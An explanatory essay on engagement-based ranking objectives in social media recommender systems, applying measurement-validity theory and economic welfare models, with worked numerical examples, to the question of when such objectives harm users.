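# Choosing and revising engagement objectives for recommender systems that harm users

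## How feeds are ranked and what an objective is

A recommender system is software that picks items for a person, such as posts, videos, songs, news stories or products, usually without the person typing a query. Social media companies use recommender systems to fill the feed, the scrolling list that users see when they open the app. Meta explains that Facebook's feed mixes posts from a user's friends, groups and pages with recommended posts from elsewhere. Because most people have more posts waiting than they could browse in one session, according to Meta, the system has to put them in order.

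The simplest way to order a feed is newest first. *Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that Instagram dropped this order in 2016 and began ranking its feed by engagement, meaning the actions a user takes on an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or watching. Most large platforms now rank in roughly this way. Engagement is appealing because users produce a huge number of these actions just by using the product. Its weakness is that people also click on things they later wish they had not seen.

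### From a catalogue to an ordered list

Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, define the recommendation task in general terms. Given a set of users and a set of items, a function f(u, i) assigns a number to each pair of user u and item i. The system recommends to each user the item with the highest f(u, i), or the top N items if there is a list to fill. Castells and Jannach call f a utility function, but their definition does not specify whose utility it represents or how to measure it, so it could include the provider's profit. In GroupLens, a news recommender from 1994, f was a prediction of the rating a user would give an article, so the users had at least stated an opinion. Research has since shifted towards records of what people viewed or bought, but Castells and Jannach note that a purchase does not show that the buyer liked the item.

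No large platform can compute f for its whole catalogue every time someone opens the app, so platforms choose items in stages. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence. First, a fast, rough program narrows perhaps billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates that might suit the user. A more detailed model then scores each candidate using dozens or hundreds of facts about the item, the user and the moment. The highest-scoring items go into the feed. Many systems also compare items with one another so that the user does not get a run of videos on the same topic.

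The score is usually a weighted sum. For each candidate the model estimates the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

score = (weight₁ × probability of action 1) + (weight₂ × probability of action 2) + …

An example with invented numbers shows how much a feed's ranking depends on the weights. Suppose a like counts 1, a comment counts 10, and a tap on "see less of this" counts −50. Two posts are candidates for the top slot.

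| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of "see less" | Score from likes and comments | Score with "see less" included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.20 | 0.175 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

On likes and comments alone, post A scores 0.10 + (10 × 0.01) = 0.20 and post B scores 0.04 + (10 × 0.03) = 0.34, so B ranks first. Adding the "see less" term subtracts 50 × 0.0005 = 0.025 from A and 50 × 0.004 = 0.20 from B, so A now ranks first, 0.175 to 0.14. Both rankings use the same model predictions with different weights.

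The size of the negative weight matters as much as its presence. Even post B gets a "see less" only four times per thousand showings, so a weight of −5 would lower its score from 0.34 to 0.32 and leave it on top. The order changes only if the weight is more negative than −40. A company could therefore truthfully say that it takes complaints into account even if they almost never change its feed.

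Real formulas are longer but have the same structure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* notes that the ranking code Twitter released in 2023 gave a high weight to the predicted chance of negative feedback, such as "not interested in this tweet". Platforms change their weights often, and Twitter had already updated the published file once by the time the institute wrote about it. The company, now called X, released the code for its For You feed again in January 2026, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes Elon Musk's promise to do so every four weeks.

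A recommender's objective is the quantity that its engineers build it to maximise. In a feed, this is usually a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities that a user will take actions such as liking or commenting on a post. Engineers can check the probabilities against behaviour. If the model predicts that each user in a group has a 3% chance of commenting on a post, about 3% of them should comment. Engineers can't check the weights this way, so a model that predicts behaviour very accurately can still serve a bad objective. Saying that a comment is worth ten likes is a judgement about value, and no amount of data on comments and likes can confirm it.

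### Six classes of signal

Companies can rank content using engagement signals, such as likes and comments, and non-engagement signals, such as a user choosing "see less". *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful classification of these signals. The paper grew out of an eight-hour workshop with 18 participants, who represented seven major platforms, three universities and one institute. Former employees of an eighth platform also attended. The organisers had drafted 20 propositions beforehand, and the group refined them and looked for consensus.

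The discussion was off the record. Jonathan Stray, one of the organisers, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that the group then added the best public evidence it could find for each proposition, much of it from the internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. Readers can look up the documents and published experiments that Cunningham and colleagues cite. But when they write that several platforms reported something, readers have to rely on the word of unnamed staff, some of whose colleagues are among the authors. This testimony is good evidence of what practitioners believe, but weaker evidence that they are right.

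The six classes are as follows. The last column, which is not in the original, gives the thing that each signal describes.

| Class | What it is | Examples | Describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether users keep choosing to come back | Daily or monthly active users, sessions | A user |
| Engagement | An action a user takes on an item | Click, like, comment, watch time | A user with an item |
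| Quality | A score for an item, whoever is looking at it, with a clear good and bad end | Informativeness, toxicity, spam | An item |
| Item-level survey | A user's answer about one particular item | "Is this post worth your time?" | A user with an item |
| User-level survey | A user's answer about their overall experience, attitudes or wellbeing | Satisfaction with the platform, bullying in the past week | A user |
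| User control | A setting or button that tells the system what to show or hide | "See less", mute, block, report | Mostly a user with an item or its source |

Engagement, controls and surveys are not always easy to tell apart. Cunningham and colleagues count a "like" as engagement rather than a control, because other people can see it and because controls act directly on what the feed shows. They count reporting a post as a control, even though a report does not necessarily change what that user sees next. The words "see more" and "see less" appear both on buttons and in surveys.

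The last column shows much of the reason engagement dominates. A ranking formula needs a number for each candidate item. A model can predict whether a user would click an item, hide it, or call it worth their time, and a quality score is already attached to the item. Retention and user-level surveys describe a person over days or months, after they have seen hundreds of items, and don't show which of those items caused the result. The signals closest to what a company or a user ultimately cares about are therefore the hardest to include in the formula.

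Cunningham and colleagues define engagement as an action on an item. Stray and colleagues add a condition, that engagement consists of behaviours "thought to correlate with value to the user, the platform, or other stakeholders". A company that gives an action a positive weight is betting that this correlation exists. Under this definition, an action that is valuable to the platform would count as engagement even if it were worth nothing to the person who took it. Stray told Hendrix that nobody can tell from a click alone what the person's experience was once they had read the article or watched the video.

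In the same interview he said that no company had ranked by engagement alone since about 2014 or 2015. Ravi Iyer, a co-author who had worked at Meta for more than four years, accepted that companies add quality signals but said that engagement terms still dominate. The two statements are compatible. In the invented formula above, too, likes and comments typically do most to determine which post ranks higher.

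### Four things "the platform maximises engagement" can mean

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish four levels at which a company can be said to have an objective, and the familiar complaint about engagement means something different at each.

Company goals are at the top. These are the measures executives use to judge the whole business or a large team, such as daily active users, revenue, and the share of views that go to posts breaking the rules. The complaint is largely mistaken at this level if *Ranking by engagement* (2023) is right that company leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a substantial amount of engagement for more daily users. Part of the evidence is that most listed platforms report a single non-financial figure each quarter, the number of active users, and that the author knew of no company that publishes its total engagement. This is suggestive,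 but managers may reward something other than what the company reports to investors.

Another kind of objective is the holdout goal. A company withholds a team's new features from a randomly chosen group of users, the holdout, and after six to twelve months compares that group with everyone else. The team's target might be a gain in daily users, in items viewed or in quality. In this sense, "the platform maximises engagement" would mean that the company credits the team for getting people to view more.

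In a launch test, engineers try a single change on some users, typically for one or two weeks, and use the resulting differences in clicks, views or quality to help decide whether to release it. Critics of these tests complain that changes are kept if they raise clicks within two weeks.

The ranking formula is the lowest level, and it works on predictions for one user and one item. At this level, the complaint means that engagement terms carry most of the weight, which is usually true.

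A single change can score well at one level and badly at another. Suppose post B holds the top slot until engineers add the "see less" term, which puts A there instead. Over a thousand showings, comments in that slot fall from 30 to 10 and likes rise from 40 to 100. The change would fail a launch test judged on comments but pass one judged on likes. Neither test would show whether people who saw fewer posts like B were more likely to be using the app a year later. The executives say they want to know this, and a holdout is designed to measure it.

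This is one reason critics and companies often misunderstand each other, since critics are thinking of the formula while company spokesmen are thinking of the annual goals. The difference between the two also means that changing the formula may not be enough. If a company adds a term for users' long-term benefit but still approves launches by their effect on clicks, later launches will tend to gradually weaken the term's effect. Stray and colleagues describe the usual protection, a guardrail metric, which later changes must not worsen beyond a set limit.

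### What counts as harm to a user

An objective harms a user if it leaves them with a worse experience or worse wellbeing than an available alternative would have. How the user feels after using a feed is therefore not enough to determine whether the objective harmed them. Someone who puts down the phone feeling low may have been low already, and someone who enjoyed the evening's videos might have enjoyed others more and slept better under a different objective.

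Four harms are at issue. Unwanted exposure, the most direct, occurs when a feed shows bullying, nudity or gore to people who did not want to see it. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the feed of someone with an eating disorder fills up with diet videos. Regretted time is time that people spent engaged but, looking back, would not choose to spend again. *Agentic AI* treats as unresolved whether ranking by watch time systematically produces it. Compulsive use is use that people want to cut down but find they cannot. Lower wellbeing is the broadest harm, and covers mood, health, relationships and a sense of purpose. Political polarisation is largely a harm to society, and it counts as a harm to users only where an experiment has measured it in the users themselves.

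How an engagement-ranked feed is judged depends heavily on the alternative it is compared with. The usual alternative is a newest-first feed, and the results are mixed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to other groups, relative to a newest-first feed. But when Facebook and Instagram moved some users to chronological feeds in 2020, in an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. This shows that a newest-first feed can be worse than a ranked one, but it doesn't vindicate ranking by engagement alone, because the ranked feeds in that experiment already included quality terms. *Better Feeds* (2025), from KGI,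 an institute at Georgetown University, calls the choice between today's default feeds and chronological ones a false choice, because many better designs exist.

An alternative should count as available if engineers could build it with known methods, which includes anything a competitor already runs. Otherwise, a company could avoid responsibility by never building one. The definition does, to some extent, treat missed benefits as harms. This is hard to avoid in a ranking system, because a slot given to one post is unavailable to another. In the preprint of their article, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) similarly argue that a rule against false news gives no guidance on what a news recommender should select, so designers may have to define what is good in order to avoid what is bad.

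### Checking an objective and changing it

Designers have to decide how to check an objective against its effects on users, both before it goes live and while it runs, and what evidence should make them change it. Specialists in educational testing would call the checking a question of validity, which is the degree to which evidence and theory support using a measure in the intended way.

A check before launch cannot show all of a ranking formula's effects, because the people who make posts respond to the formula once it is running. Iyer told Hendrix that publishers used to complain to Meta that its incentives had them putting out work they were not proud of. A two-week trial on a small group of users gives publishers little time or reason to adapt.

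Companies do revise their objectives, as YouTube did in 2012 when it moved from maximising clicks to maximising a mixture of clicks and watch time. But there is no agreed standard for when they should. According to Stray and colleagues, when a change improves some measure of value but lowers engagement, people inside the company currently negotiate over whether the gain is worth the loss. Stray and colleagues offer no rule for settling the argument, and they list setting priorities among values as a major open problem.

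## What validity means for a ranking objective

Nobody can observe how valuable a post is to the person reading it. Psychologists call this kind of abstract quantity a construct, and they have to infer it from things they can observe. Intelligence and depression are also constructs. A construct's operationalisation is the observable quantity that a researcher or engineer uses in its place. In a feed, this is usually the weighted sum of predicted likes, comments and other actions.

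An operationalisation can fail to match its construct in ordinary cases. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) give the example of income as a measure of socioeconomic status. Income separates a chief executive from a barista well enough, but it ranks an artist with a large fortune and a small income too low. Similarly, a feed that ranks by comments will undervalue a helpful post that gives readers nothing to argue about.

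The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), a joint handbook from three American professional associations, treats validity as a property of a particular interpretation of test scores for a proposed use, so the same number can support one interpretation and not another. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." For example, viewing time may be poor evidence of whether watching did people any good, even if it is excellent evidence of how long they watched.

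Salaudeen and colleagues, writing about AI evaluation, add that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond the measurement. A company that claims only that its top-ranked posts attract comments can check this by counting comments. If it claims, or acts as though, those posts are good for users, it needs more evidence than a comment count.

### Five kinds of evidence

The *Standards* list five kinds of evidence for validity. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) worked out what each would mean for a recommender system, using Twitter as their example. One of them was an intern at Twitter, one an employee and one a paid consultant.

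Evidence based on content concerns whether a measure covers the whole construct. A maths exam with no geometry would fall short, as would a platform that records only clicks. Milli and colleagues conclude that part of the remedy is to change the product. If users have no way to express regret or ask for fewer posts of some kind, no formula can recover that information from their behaviour, so designers have to give them better ways to express it.

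Evidence based on response processes concerns why people respond as they do. A reading test is meant to reward careful reading, but some pupils may have noticed that the longest answer is usually correct. Researchers can find out by asking pupils to think aloud as they work. On Twitter, according to Milli and colleagues, people marked tweets as favourites to show that they liked them, to bookmark them, or to end a conversation. The log records the same tap in each case, so researchers have to ask users why they tapped.

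Evidence based on internal structure shows whether the parts of a measure relate to one another as theory predicts. If the questions in a test are meant to get harder, fewer people should answer the later ones correctly. In a feed, reposting something should be stronger evidence that a user valued it than clicking on it. Milli and colleagues focused on this kind of evidence when they assessed their model of value at Twitter.

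Researchers can also compare a measure with variables outside it. A new depression questionnaire, for example, should agree more with existing depression questionnaires than with questionnaires about other disorders. Milli and colleagues suggest checking whether a feed's score predicts what users say they value in surveys, and whether it varies with the race or sex of a post's author. Agreement supports a measure only if the other measure is sound. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that also count arrests in place of crimes, but all of them would share that flaw. Similarly, two feed scores could agree because both are built from likes and comments, even if neither measures what users value.

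The final kind of evidence is based on consequences and is often called consequential validity. Milli and colleagues imagine a school that uses a maths test to sort pupils into beginner and advanced classes, expecting everyone to learn more in the right class. If the pupils do no better, the school may have reason to reassess the test. Similarly, if a platform starts ranking by some measure of value and more users complain or quit, its designers have reason to revise the measure.

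This is sensible, but it leaves out checking whether the measure caused the problem before revising it. The pupils might have failed to improve because the test put them in the wrong classes, or because the advanced class had a bad teacher. Complaints about a feed might rise because the new objective selects worse posts, or because the company has just made the complaint button easier to find.

### Tracing a harm to its source

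The most influential account of how to do this is *Validity* (Messick, 1989), a chapter in a handbook on educational measurement. Textbooks had traditionally divided validity into three types, which concerned a test's content, its correlation with some outcome, and the construct it was meant to measure. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the American test developer Educational Testing Service, argued that all three were parts of construct validity, and that the social consequences of testing were part of it too.

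*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995), a shorter statement of the theory, describes two ways a measure can go wrong. Construct under-representation means that the measure leaves out part of what it is meant to capture. Construct-irrelevant variance means that the measure varies for reasons unrelated to the construct. For example, a history exam written in difficult prose gives poor readers scores that are too low for their knowledge of history, and a reading test gives scores that are too high to pupils who already know the passage.

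His rule for consequences follows from these two faults. Bad consequences do not by themselves make the use of a test invalid, but they "should not be attributable to any source of test invalidity". If pupils lose places on a course because a history exam measured their reading instead, that is a measurement problem. If the exam was accurate and they lost out because they knew less history, any objection is about social policy.

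Measurement specialists have often misunderstood this, partly because of Messick's wording. In the same article he defines validity as an evaluative summary of the evidence for a score and of the actual and potential consequences of using it, which sounds as though every consequence counts. He also rejected "consequential validity" as a separate type of validity, though people still use the phrase.

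Suppose a platform ranks videos by expected viewing time but wants to measure how much users value a video in retrospect. Two videos that each hold people for 20 minutes get the same score, even if most viewers of one later wish they had stopped after five. If the platform keeps showing the regretted video, the resulting harm comes from construct under-representation, because regret is part of the construct but the score doesn't reflect it. The designers should look for a signal of regret to add to the score.

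Autoplay, which starts a video without the user choosing to play it, causes a different problem. Milli and colleagues remark that watching a video presumably became a less useful signal after Twitter introduced autoplay. The extra viewing is construct-irrelevant variance, but it distorts a comparison between videos only if it favours some over others. Suppose people who choose video A watch it for 4 minutes on average, and people who choose video B watch for 3. If autoplay adds a minute to each, A still has the higher average, at 5 minutes to 4. If it adds half a minute to A and two and a half to B, perhaps because B often comes on after people have put down their phones, B has the higher average, at 5.5 minutes to 4.5. A platform could test for this by switching autoplay off for randomly chosen users and checking whether the order of the videos changes.

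Suppose the score measures perfectly how much each viewer values each post. Some pupils greatly enjoy posts that mock a classmate, and do not regret it afterwards. The feed shows them more of these posts, and the classmate, who also uses the app, suffers. An objective that took account of the people in a post would have spared the classmate, so this is a harm in the sense used here. It comes from the decision to rank by value to the viewer alone, not from an error in measuring that value, so by Messick's rule it is a problem of policy.

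Redefining the construct would avoid this conclusion. If the designers had set out to measure a post's value to everyone it affects, the classmate's distress would be a missing part of the construct, and the fault would again be under-representation. A company could also narrow the construct by saying that it only ever meant to measure what users want at the moment of watching, which would exclude regret. Messick called the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". In his example, skill at explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but relevant to a test of the broader ability that American maths teachers call mathematical power.

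So the rule can sort harms only after someone has defined the construct. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 tests of AI systems, also argues that without a precise account of the intended concept, it is hard to tell a failure of measurement from a disagreement about the concept. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* observes that machine-learning practitioners tend to jump from a vague idea to an instrument, with little attempt to define the idea explicitly. A feed's designers should write down what they mean by value before they see any evidence of harm, so that they can't choose a definition afterward to clear themselves.

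### Whether consequences belong to validity at all

People in testing disagreed about whether consequences had anything to do with validity, and in 1997 the journal *Educational Measurement: Issues and Practice* published an exchange about it. Lorrie Shepard, in *The Centrality of Test Use and Consequences for Test Validity*, argued that people give tests for a purpose, so evaluating a test requires asking whether it serves that purpose. Robert Linn agreed, and worried that test makers would give consequences lower priority if consequences no longer counted as part of validity.

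In *Consequential Validity: Right Concern—Wrong Concept*, James Popham replied that test makers and users should study consequences, but that the word "validity" should refer only to the accuracy of what people infer from scores. William Mehrens took the same side. By analogy, if a school used an accurate thermometer to send home every child with a slight fever, the policy might be foolish, but the readings would still be correct.

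*The Measurement-Entitlement Gap* (2026), a preprint about inferring personal traits from digital records, summarises the account Denny Borsboom and colleagues gave in *The Concept of Validity* (2004): a measure is valid if the attribute exists and differences in the attribute cause differences in the measurement. On this account, the consequences of using a measure don't affect its validity. The standard is still demanding, because a feed's score would be invalid if there were no single attribute called "value to the user" for it to measure. Gregory Cizek (2012) argued that two separate inquiries are necessary, one into what scores mean and one into whether their use is justified.

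Shepard (2016) still held that researchers should evaluate validity for particular uses, but she thought her own side had made a mistake. Messick had presented his theory as a four-cell table that separated evidence from consequences and the interpretation of a test from its use. She thought this encouraged people to treat inherently connected things as separate.

Michael Kane's argument-based approach largely avoids the quarrel over the word. Kane asks whoever uses a score to set out the whole chain of claims that leads from people's responses to the decision, and then to look for evidence on the weakest claims. Claims about what a score means and claims about what its use will achieve both go into the chain. For a feed, it might look like this:

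1. The model correctly predicts how likely a user is to like an item, comment on it or keep watching it.
2. The weighted sum of these predictions reflects how much the user values the item.
3. Items that are valuable one at a time are still valuable when a user sees many of them in a row.
4. Ranking by this score leaves users at least as well off as ranking by any other available objective.

Engineers already check claim 1 against behaviour, but better predictions don't support the other claims. Claim 3 is easy to overlook. Even if a system accurately scores each of eight videos as well worth watching, someone who watches all eight might lose two hours of sleep.

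The approach can fail if whoever writes down the chain leaves out an assumption. Messick warned that an argument may be incomplete or miss the point, and he found a gap in one of Kane's examples, a test that assigns students to remedial algebra or calculus. Kane identified seven assumptions behind the test but did not examine the total score, which lets a student make up for weakness in one algebra skill with strength in another. The alternative would be to require a minimum in each skill. Similarly, in a feed ranked by a weighted sum, enough predicted comments can outweigh any predicted number of "see less" taps, unless the designers add a rule that excludes posts above a certain complaint rate.

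All these papers are about tests, but their implications for a feed designer who has found a harm are fairly clear.

| Position | If viewing time omits regret | If the score measures value to the viewer perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Shepard, Linn | The objective is not valid for ranking, so change it | The harm still counts against using the score to rank, so change the use |
| Messick | The harm reveals under-representation, so repair the measure | The measure is sound, so treat the harm as a problem of policy |
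| Popham, Mehrens, Cizek | The inference from viewing to value is wrong, so repair the measure | The inference is right, so ask separately whether to use it |
| Borsboom and colleagues | Differences in value do not produce differences in the score, so it is not valid | The measure is valid, and whether to use it is another question |
| Kane | Claim 2 fails | Claim 4 fails |

Nobody in this table would tell the designer to carry on as before. They disagree mostly about the diagnosis, especially whether to call the second kind of harm a failure of validity. The diagnosis strongly affects the choice of remedy. A daily time limit might reduce the harm from regretted videos, but the feed would still promote them. A more accurate model of what each viewer enjoys would make things worse for the classmate whom other pupils mock.

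The dispute could also affect who has to examine an objective's consequences. If validity includes consequences, a team has to look at what happened to users before it can say that it has validated its objective. The team could leave that work to another department, or to nobody, if validity covers only accuracy. Linn had this worry, and it seems reasonable for a large company. The case for separating accuracy from use is also weaker for a feed than for a school test, because a test score can be informative even if nobody acts on it, while a company computes a ranking score in order to rank. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, a history of the field, describes Kane's approach as the contemporary theory and the place of consequences as still under debate.

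### How the idea reached computing

Jacobs and Wallach brought this literature to computer scientists in a 2021 paper. They argued that many harms from software arise because engineers confuse a construct with its operationalisation. They list seven aspects of construct validity, from whether the measurements look plausible to the consequences of using them.

Jacobs and Wallach's most instructive example for a feed is a study of American health care by Obermeyer and colleagues. Some programs offer extra help to patients with complicated illnesses, and software chooses the patients who seem likely to benefit most. The designers assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs, and they used the predicted cost of care as the measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black, and that Black and white patients with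 similar predicted costs were not equally healthy. Cost depends on access to care as well as on illness, and patients with equal needs did not have equal access.

The investigators started with a troubling consequence of the health care software and traced it to construct-irrelevant variance, much as Messick recommended. The software could have predicted costs perfectly and still have chosen the wrong patients. Feed ranking has the same structure, since companies routinely record engagement and use it in place of something they cannot observe.

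Jacobs and Wallach credit the idea of consequential validity to Messick and, like him, treat it as one aspect of construct validity. But they ask more broadly than he did how using a measure shapes the world and whether that is a world we want. They say a measure should not be used wherever it would compromise values we wish to uphold, whether or not anyone can show that the harm came from a fault in the measure. The feed that spreads mockery fails by their standard, although its measurement would not be at fault under Messick's rule.

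Researchers who evaluate AI systems have since taken up this vocabulary, but some leave out the part about consequences. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines the use of language models to grade other models' answers, adopts Jacobs and Wallach's list, including consequential validity. Salaudeen and colleagues make consequential validity one of five main types. They ask, for example, whether an emphasis on olympiad maths problems leads developers to neglect other kinds of reasoning. They do not fold everything into construct validity, because a score can be useful for predicting some outcome even if nobody agrees on what it measures. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) omits consequences and names content, criterion and construct validity as the three types that researchers can evaluate.

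Much of this work finds that people rarely check validity of any kind. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that validity has received limited attention, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks to support a similar complaint. While a poor benchmark misleads the people who read its results, a poor ranking objective affects users directly because the software acts on every score without anyone reading it.

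### How a ranking objective differs from a test

Messick's theory covers more than tests, because he used "score" to mean any summary of consistent behaviour, which would include a log of clicks. But a feed computes its score continuously and uses it to decide what the user sees next, whereas a school test takes a sample of what a pupil can do and then ends. This difference creates problems that test makers face only in a milder form.

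A ranking system searches many candidates for the highest scores, so it tends to select items whose scores most overstate their value to the user. Suppose it must fill ten slots from 1,000 posts. For 990 of them, the score equals the value to the user, which is never more than 5. The other ten are worth only 1 each, but they score 6 because they provoke so many angry comments. An auditor who checked posts at random would find the score right 99% of the time, yet all ten posts in the feed would have the wrong score. Auditors should therefore draw their sample from the top of the feed, because a typical post is a poor guide to the posts that people will see.

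The objective also changes the behaviour that designers use to check it. Milli and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared randomly chosen recommendations with ones an algorithm had selected. They point out that if engineers had built the algorithm to maximise clicks, people might click more on its selections for reasons other than greater value. A designer who took the extra clicks as confirmation that the objective was working would be relying on behaviour the objective itself had produced.

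Tests, too, can alter what they measure if enough depends on them. Jacobs and Wallach describe American school districts that judged teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores and used the results to decide who kept their jobs. Schools manipulated their scores, and teachers taught to the test, narrowing their lessons to what it covered. These effects come about through the decisions of teachers and officials, over terms and years. In a feed, software uses the score to choose what the user sees next within seconds, and the user's reaction becomes data for later predictions.

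The most basic check on a test is to repeat it and see whether the result is stable, but even this is harder to interpret for a ranking objective. Jacobs and Wallach mention a New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The teacher had 26 years' experience and was very unlikely to have changed that much, so the measure was almost certainly at fault. If a user's predicted interest in diet videos rises from 6 to 96 over a year, the measure may be unreliable, or it may be accurate because a year of diet videos has changed what the user wants to watch.

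Pupils also know they are taking a test and usually try to do well, which helps examiners interpret a wrong answer. Someone who pauses over a post is not trying to answer a question about it. People who learn that a system is recording them may also behave differently. *The Measurement-Entitlement Gap* argues that office workers may change how they write and put effort into whatever the monitoring software records. The paper relies more on reasoning than on measurements and has not been peer reviewed. A feed user who knows that pausing counts might well hurry past an upsetting news story they would have liked to read.

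Evidence based on consequences is easier to collect for a feed than for most tests, though, so the designer of a feed has less excuse for not having it. Messick included potential consequences in his theory "with some trepidation", because they are difficult to forecast, and suggested comparing the benefits and risks of a proposed test with those of the alternatives. A school system can seldom assign different exams to pupils at random and follow them for a year, but a platform can do the equivalent with a holdout.

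Evidence of validity also goes out of date. Milli and colleagues note that the right weights change as people's use of a platform changes, as it did when videos began to play automatically. Designers therefore need to gather new evidence after launch, once users and the people who write for them have had time to adapt.

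## Models of when engagement and user welfare come apart

Even a company that wanted only to make its users happy could harm them by maximising engagement. Economists and computer scientists have shown this with mathematical models of people using a feed. They usually define a user's welfare, or utility, as how well off the user is by their own considered judgement, and look for the conditions under which more engagement lowers it.

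### Watching more than one wants to

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest who has eaten nearly all of them may want the host to refill the bowl or to move it somewhere else. The host can't tell which from the number of crisps eaten.

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two decision-makers. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user goes straight to the next one. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and when to stop, but it can stop only after an item that did not appeal to the impulsive self. In this model, only the reflective self's utility counts as welfare.

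Four numbers describe a session. The average value of an item, while the reflective self is still interested, is v. The value of whatever else the user could do in the same time is W. After each item, the reflective self wants another with probability q. An item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. On average the user watches 1/(1 − q) items willingly, gaining v − W from each, and then p/(1 − p) more after having had enough, losing W on each:

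session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If welfare would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose a platform can show someone woodworking videos or prank clips. Each item of either kind is worth 3 to the person while they are interested, and the time it takes is worth 1 elsewhere. The person wants four woodworking videos on average (q = 0.75) but only two prank clips (q = 0.5).

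| | Watched willingly | Watched on impulse | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodworking, free to leave (p = 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Pranks, free to leave (p = 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Pranks, with impulse (p = 0.75) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Pranks, with more impulse (p = 0.8) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

When the person can leave freely, woodworking gives both the longer session and the higher welfare, so a platform that maximises session length makes the right choice. Once the pranks appeal to impulse, they give the longer session, and the same platform switches to them and cuts the person's welfare from 8 to 1. Engagement would climb steadily as the pranks became more moreish, then fall to zero if they became any more moreish than in the last row, because the person would stop opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, session length always peaks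 when welfare reaches zero.

Moreishness can also rise with quality. Suppose woodworking videos become both more gripping and more valuable, so that p rises from 0 to 0.5 and v from 3 to 3.5. The session lengthens from four items to five, and welfare rises from 8 to 9. If the trend continues until p is about 0.92, the session reaches nearly 16 items and welfare falls to zero. A five-item session therefore produces a welfare of 9 here but only 1 with the pranks, and a platform that records only session length can't distinguish the two cases.

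### When engagement is a good guide

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is not the best for the user, there are only two reasons why. It may be more moreish than the best content, or it may hold the reflective self's interest for longer while giving less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. The second reason applies even to people with perfect self-control.

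Engagement is a good guide to welfare if no item is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable. The proof shows that maximising engagement loses at most about 1.1 of the 8 units of welfare if p never exceeds 0.1, every item's value is within 0.1 of 3, and the best feed is the freely watched woodworking one. A site that carries only lectures might meet both conditions, but a general video app probably would not, because its items vary so much in value.

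Inserting a suggested break might show a company whether its feed meets these conditions, which session lengths alone cannot do. People who are still interested will carry on, while those staying only on impulse will tend to leave, so many departures right after the break would suggest a moreish feed. Offering a menu of videos instead of a single next one does not remove the problem, because any thumbnail can trigger the impulse to keep watching. If each of ten thumbnails independently has a 10% chance of doing so, there is a 65% chance that at least one will.

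The model's weakest premise is that people correctly predict how a visit will turn out on average, and stay away if it would leave them worse off. So nobody in the model can lose by using the app, compared with never opening it. This premise does not fit someone who opens an app fifty times a day out of habit. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they model users as static, and that habit may play a major role in overconsumption. One could also object that the impulsive self's enjoyment should count for something, which would make the prank feed look less bad.

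### Recommending what people will not watch

Recommending whatever is best for people may not help them, because they may not watch it. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) recall in *Recommendation and Temptation* that one of them rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, and returned it unwatched four months later. That author later watched it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

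In one model, each item has some enrichment, which is its real value to the user, and some temptation, which is its immediate appeal. The user can choose an item on the platform or something outside it, and picks the option with the highest weighted average of enrichment and temptation, with weights of, for example, 0.4 and 0.6.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Pull on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
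| Documentary | 10 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Quiz show | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Gossip clip | 2 | 9 | 6.2 |
| Another app | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, the user goes to the other app and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends all three videos, the user picks the gossip clip and gets 2. The platform does best by leaving out the gossip clip and recommending the quiz show, which gives the user 6. But the user's alternative might instead be revising for an exam, which has an enrichment of 12, no temptation and a pull of 4.8. Recommending the quiz show would then do harm, so the platform should recommend nothing tempting.

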